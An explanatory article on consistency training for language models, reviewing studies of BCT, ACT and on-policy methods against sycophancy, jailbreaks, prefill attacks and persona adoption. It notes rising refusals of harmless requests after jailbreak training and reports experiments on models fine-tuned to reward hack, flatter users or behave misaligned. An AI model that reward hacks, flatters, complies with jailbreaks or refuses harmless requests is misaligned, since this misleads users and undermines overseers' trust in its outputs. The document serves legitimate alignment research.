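Even the right penalty helps only if the nuisance's relation to the label changes. In the scanner example, suppose the visible signs of disease give the right answer only 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the scanner among patients with the same diagnosis. The scanner matches the diagnosis 90% of the time, so the most accurate classifier follows the scanner whenever it disagrees with the visible signs.

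| Scanner matches diagnosis at test time | Classifier that follows the scanner | Invariant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% |

Invariance costs 10 points if patients keep going to the same hospitals and gains 30 if the scanner becomes uninformative.

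## Language models and irrelevant changes to the prompt

Natural shifts rarely come with an unshifted copy of each input. Such pairs are easy to make with text, because a designer can write the same question with and without an irrelevant remark.

The first stability penalties for text were used to train classifiers. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be changed slightly even though the word itself can't. In *SMART* (2020), Jiang, He and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with a penalty on the largest change in output that a small change to the embeddings could cause. This is much like virtual adversarial training, but uses the KL divergence in both directions. In *R-Drop* (2021), Liang, Wu and colleagues kept the text unchanged and compared two passes with different dropout, as in the Π-model, but used the KL divergence as the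 distance. Both groups mainly wanted higher accuracy on ordinary benchmarks.

### From class probabilities to whole responses

A chatbot produces a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and there are far too many possible sequences to compare their probabilities one by one. Training can estimate the difference from samples instead. Let $x$ be a clean prompt, $\tilde x$ the same prompt with an irrelevant cue, $\theta_0$ the model's parameters before training and $\theta$ its current ones. If $y$ is a response that the original model gives to the clean prompt, then

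$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big) + H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the original model's responses and does not depend on $\theta$. The left side is the usual fine-tuning loss, summed over the tokens of $y$. Fine-tuning a model to give its own clean response to the altered prompt is therefore an output-difference penalty with a stop-gradient on the anchor. It needs no separate classification loss to prevent collapse, because the fixed targets differ between prompts and no constant response can match them all.

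Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced this method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). They tested nine kinds of bias in models that reason step by step, and training against one kind also reduced the other eight. BCT doesn't need correct answers, but it needs a prompt without the biasing cue, which is not always available. For example, a model may favour whichever option comes first, and a multiple-choice question always has a first option.

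### Matching tokens or activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied BCT to sycophancy and jailbreaks. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's opinion even when that opinion is wrong. A jailbreak frames a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. The researchers generated a response to each clean prompt with the model's original weights, then fine-tuned the model for one epoch to give the same responses to the altered prompts.

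They also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the model's internal activations. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to it. If $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is this list at token position $t$ after layer $l$, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\big)\big\|^2\Big],$$

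where sg is a stop-gradient. ACT uses only the prompts, so it needs no responses at all.

Before training, the team tested whether matching activations could work. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on prompts without a suggested answer and pasted them into its runs on prompts where the user suggested a wrong one. With this patching at every layer and prompt position, the model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 65% when they patched a single layer and 49% without patching. The 86% is probably close to the maximum. The model answers 61% of these questions correctly without a suggestion, so if its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose the suggested one 13% of the time anyway.

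Training diverged when the penalty covered all token positions, so Irpan and colleagues applied it only to the shared tokens at the end of both prompts, after the cue. They used a penalty weight of 1 for BCT and $10^{-4}$ for ACT, and found that even small gradients from the activation penalty could change behaviour a lot. The two weights are not comparable because ACT sums squared differences over many activations.

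The training cues were statements that the user preferred a particular wrong answer. The test used the same kind of cue on new questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. One baseline, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained the model to prefer its response to the unaltered prompt over its response to the altered one. Another fine-tuned the model on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer, followed by its accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions.

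| Model | No training | BCT | ACT | DPO | Older model's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
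| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

On the Gemma models, BCT and ACT both raised avoidance by 10 to 15 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five, BCT gained 3.2 points and ACT 0.7, which is within the margin of error. Both methods slightly lowered its MMLU accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT achieved less than half the improvement from patching, perhaps because it covered only the shared tokens at the end of the prompt.

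The last column shows why the model's own responses are useful as targets. On Gemma 2 2B, training on the older model's responses reduced sycophancy as much as BCT did but lowered MMLU accuracy by 8 points. On Gemini, it lowered accuracy by 24 points and made sycophancy worse. The benefit of the penalty itself remains unclear, because no baseline was trained on the altered questions with their correct answers, the equivalent of labelled perturbed copies.

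BCT and ACT seem to work differently. On Gemma 3 4B, training with BCT increased the distance between activations on clean and altered prompts, while training with ACT hardly changed the BCT loss.

BCT was much more effective than ACT against jailbreaks. On Gemini, it reduced the average success rate of attacks from over half to about 6%. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous, about 76% instead of 94%. ACT caused fewer of these unnecessary refusals than BCT. The published averages combine results for the kinds of jailbreaks used in training with results for new kinds.

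### When the cue carries information

A user's suggestion is often relevant, because users are often right. In the sycophancy data of Irpan and colleagues, the suggested answer was always wrong, in both training and testing. A model could do well on this data by learning never to choose the user's answer.

Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly on its own, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options. The table compares the accuracy of three ways of treating a user's suggestion, when the user is always wrong and when the user is right 80% of the time, independently of whether the model is right.

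| Treatment of the suggestion | User always wrong | User right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it | 0% | 80% |
| Ignore it | 60% | 60% |
| Never choose it | 64% | 13% |

The third policy is by far the worst with typical users, but it ranks best on a test that contains only wrong suggestions. Accuracy on unaltered questions does not reveal the problem either, because those questions contain no suggestions. The title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) states a related concern, that consistency training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which ones to follow. A sycophancy test should therefore include users who are right and users who give good reasons.

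### Penalties on other parts of the transformer

Each transformer layer consists mainly of attention, which controls how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and a small network called the MLP, which then processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for each part. The attention penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention patterns on the clean and altered prompts. The MLP penalty is one minus the cosine similarity between the MLP's activations on the two prompts. The MLP's weights stay fixed during training, so its activations can become more alike only if attention passes on less of the cue.

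The team measured bias as the increase in how often the model chooses a wrong answer when the user suggests it. On Gemma 3 4B, training with the MLP penalty reduced the bias from 53 percentage points to 7 with cosine distance and to 16 with the squared difference. Averaged over five models, the attention penalty removed 98% of the bias on held-out prompts and the MLP penalty removed 81%, both more than BCT.

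These gains did not carry over to every form of sycophancy. After training with the attention penalty, Gemma 3 4B's bias on MMLU fell by 99%, but the model still gave sycophantic answers 77% of the time on a separate benchmark from Anthropic. Gautam and colleagues report that none of the methods worked on that benchmark.

Another experiment used cues of the same kind with new content. Harmless biographical facts in a prompt can lead a model to answer as the person they describe. With 32 such facts, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took on the identity of a harmful figure 93% of the time. After BCT with facts about Hitler, it did so for none of the 44 figures tested, 43 of whom were absent from training. Training with facts about Gandhi worked equally well. The MLP penalty also stopped the model from adopting identities, but with facts about benign figures it lowered the answers' average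 safety score from 90 to 60 out of 100.

To test more clearly different kinds of cues, the researchers trained Gemma 3 27B against one failure and measured others. "Frustration" is a judge's score, from 0 to 10, for distress in the model's responses after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. "Prefill" is the increase in harmful compliance when someone inserts the opening words of the model's response. Sycophancy is measured relative to the untrained model. Lower scores are better on every measure.

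| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, MLP penalty | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, BCT | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, BCT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy and greatly reduced frustration. It did not reduce jailbreaks themselves, although Irpan and colleagues found that BCT sharply reduced them on the same model, so it is unclear what this training taught the model. Training against frustration made jailbreaks much more successful. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. The table covers only one model and one method per failure, so it shows that both helpful and harmful transfer can occur, but not how common they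 are.

The prefill column also shows a limit of activation penalties. In these models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so text inserted after the prompt cannot change any activation within the prompt. A penalty that compares those activations is therefore zero and provides no training signal, even when the inserted text changes the response. BCT can still work because it compares predictions from the start of the response onward.

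### Training on the model's current responses

BCT fine-tunes on a fixed set of good responses, so the model gets no feedback on the responses that it would actually give to the altered prompts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, addressed this by sampling new responses throughout training. At each step, the current model responds to the altered prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then scores every token of that response, given the clean prompt. The penalty on token $y_t$ is

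$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

The sum of these terms, averaged over the current model's responses, is a KL divergence with its arguments in the opposite order from BCT's. The order matters most for responses that the original model would almost never give to a clean prompt. If a cue raises the probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.1% to 30%, the divergence is 0.35 in BCT's order and 1.46 in the opposite order.

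The sycophancy experiments covered three models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. On average, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. The test questions were new, but the cues had the same format as in training, so the experiments did not test whether the improvement extends to new kinds of cue.

On-policy training also did less damage to general ability. After sycophancy training with BCT, gpt-oss-20b lost 15 to 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, but it lost only about 7 with the on-policy method. After jailbreak training with BCT, its scores on all three fell below 10%. Irpan and colleagues saw no such drop, so the BCT baseline may have been poorly tuned for this model, which would exaggerate the advantage of on-policy training. The on-policy method needs more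 computation because it generates new responses at every step.

Han and colleagues also reversed the roles of the two prompts. The frozen model received a relevant safety fact, such as the age below which children should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and the current model was trained to respond similarly without it. Training and test facts came from different domains. On-policy training raised safety awareness in the test domains more than ordinary fine-tuning did on two of three models, and matched it on the third. The experiment tests transfer across subjects, but it trains the model to recall relevant information rather than to ignore irrelevant cues.

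Both methods withstood a fixed set of new jailbreaks about equally well. When the researchers trained an attacker against each model, almost no attacks succeeded against the model trained on-policy. The size of its advantage over the BCT baseline is uncertain because the paper's abstract, introduction and results give conflicting rates of successful attacks on the baseline, ranging from 5% to 87%.

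### When the clean response is already bad

All these methods assume that the model responds well to the clean prompt. For their jailbreak data, Irpan and colleagues kept only the requests that the model refused when they were put plainly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studies models for which this assumption can fail.

They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to misbehave in one of four ways:

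- **Reward hacking.** The model exploits flaws in how someone scores its work, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on narrow harmful advice, such as risky financial tips, makes the model harmful on unrelated topics.
- **Spurious correlation.** The model uses a misleading feature to judge restaurant reviews.
- **Sycophancy.** The model confirms users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Its training examples contained only correct answers that it confirmed.

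They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the misbehaviour again. For ACT and BCT, the table gives the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell, followed by the average change in percentage points. Each cell covers 20 runs.

| Misbehaviour | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
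| Sycophancy | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

ACT and BCT both strongly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment. ACT increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs, while BCT's increase was not statistically significant. The other five methods fine-tune the model on its own responses, usually after scoring, filtering or revising them. Across these five methods, sycophancy fell in only a quarter of 174 runs, and emergent misalignment fell in 72% of 160 runs.

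#### Why the effects differ

One possible cause is how a method selects responses. Suppose it generates $k$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If $\eta(s)$ is the probability that a response with score $s$ is misaligned, the kept response is misaligned with probability $\mathbb{E}[\eta(S_{\max})]$, where $S_{\max}$ is the highest of the $k$ scores. Selection therefore makes misalignment more common if $\eta$ rises with the score and less common if $\eta$ falls. For example, if 30% of responses are sycophantic and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three, the kept response is sycophantic 66% of the time if sycophantic responses always score highest, 30% if the score is unrelated to sycophancy, and 3% if they always score lowest.

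In practice, $\eta$ was nearly flat, and for reward hacking, keeping a single unselected response worked about as well as choosing among several. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from fine-tuning on self-generated responses, whose overall distribution differs from the model's usual output. A baseline trained on one unselected response per prompt reduced reward hacking by 7 points, which supports their conclusion for that behavior. But the baseline left sycophancy almost unchanged, while several methods that select or revise responses increased it. Selection or revision therefore still seems to matter for sycophancy, despite the nearly flat curves.

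Their broader explanation is that consistency training removes erratic misbehaviour and strengthens coherent misbehaviour. Sycophantic responses mostly followed one template of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. As evidence, they compared the responses of an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the same prompts, and found that the divergence was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This comparison measures disagreement between two models, so it is only indirect evidence of how stable either model's behaviour is under perturbation.

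Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the fact that their own models started out sycophantic, so the clean responses used as targets often contained the same fault. This is the problem of stable errors again, with whole responses. It is less obvious how this explanation applies to their published example, in which the clean prompt only asks for a calculation and includes no answer from the user to agree with. The models may have learned to give approval whether or not there was anything to approve.

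#### How far the finding reaches

The researchers created all the misbehaviour by fine-tuning, and faults that arise in normal development may respond differently. Language models judged many of the outputs and may have made mistakes. The 70-billion-parameter models had only one run per setting, and the study did not test deliberate deception.

Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the Llama models without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In the instruction-tuned versions, the average change was −0.2 points. This difference is the most important limit on the finding, which is therefore a stronger warning for developers who apply consistency training before instruction tuning than for those who apply it afterwards.

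Consistency training also affected behaviour it did not target. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The scores remained low, but they increased in 489 of 494 runs, which supports Africa and Mani's advice to repeat safety tests after consistency training.

### Consistency as a general objective

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that many faults of language models become visible only when someone compares responses to related prompts. They propose to train on such relations directly. A designer specifies a relation $R$ between inputs and a relation $S$ that should hold between the outputs whenever $R$ holds. The consistency score $\phi$ is −1 if $R$ holds and $S$ does not, and 0 otherwise. Training maximises the average of $\phi$ alongside an ordinary objective that prevents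 trivial solutions.

For sycophancy, $R$ holds between prompts that differ only in the user's stated preference, and $S$ holds between answers that mean the same. Other relations require the output to change in a particular way. For example, a model that learns a new fact should start rejecting statements that contradict it. In principle, a designer could combine both kinds of relation, requiring a model to keep its answer when a user merely disagrees and to change it when the user points out a real mistake. That would address the problem of informative cues, but someone would have to decide which objections are sound.

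Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can amplify sycophancy. Like other stability penalties, their score does not distinguish stable errors from stable correct answers.
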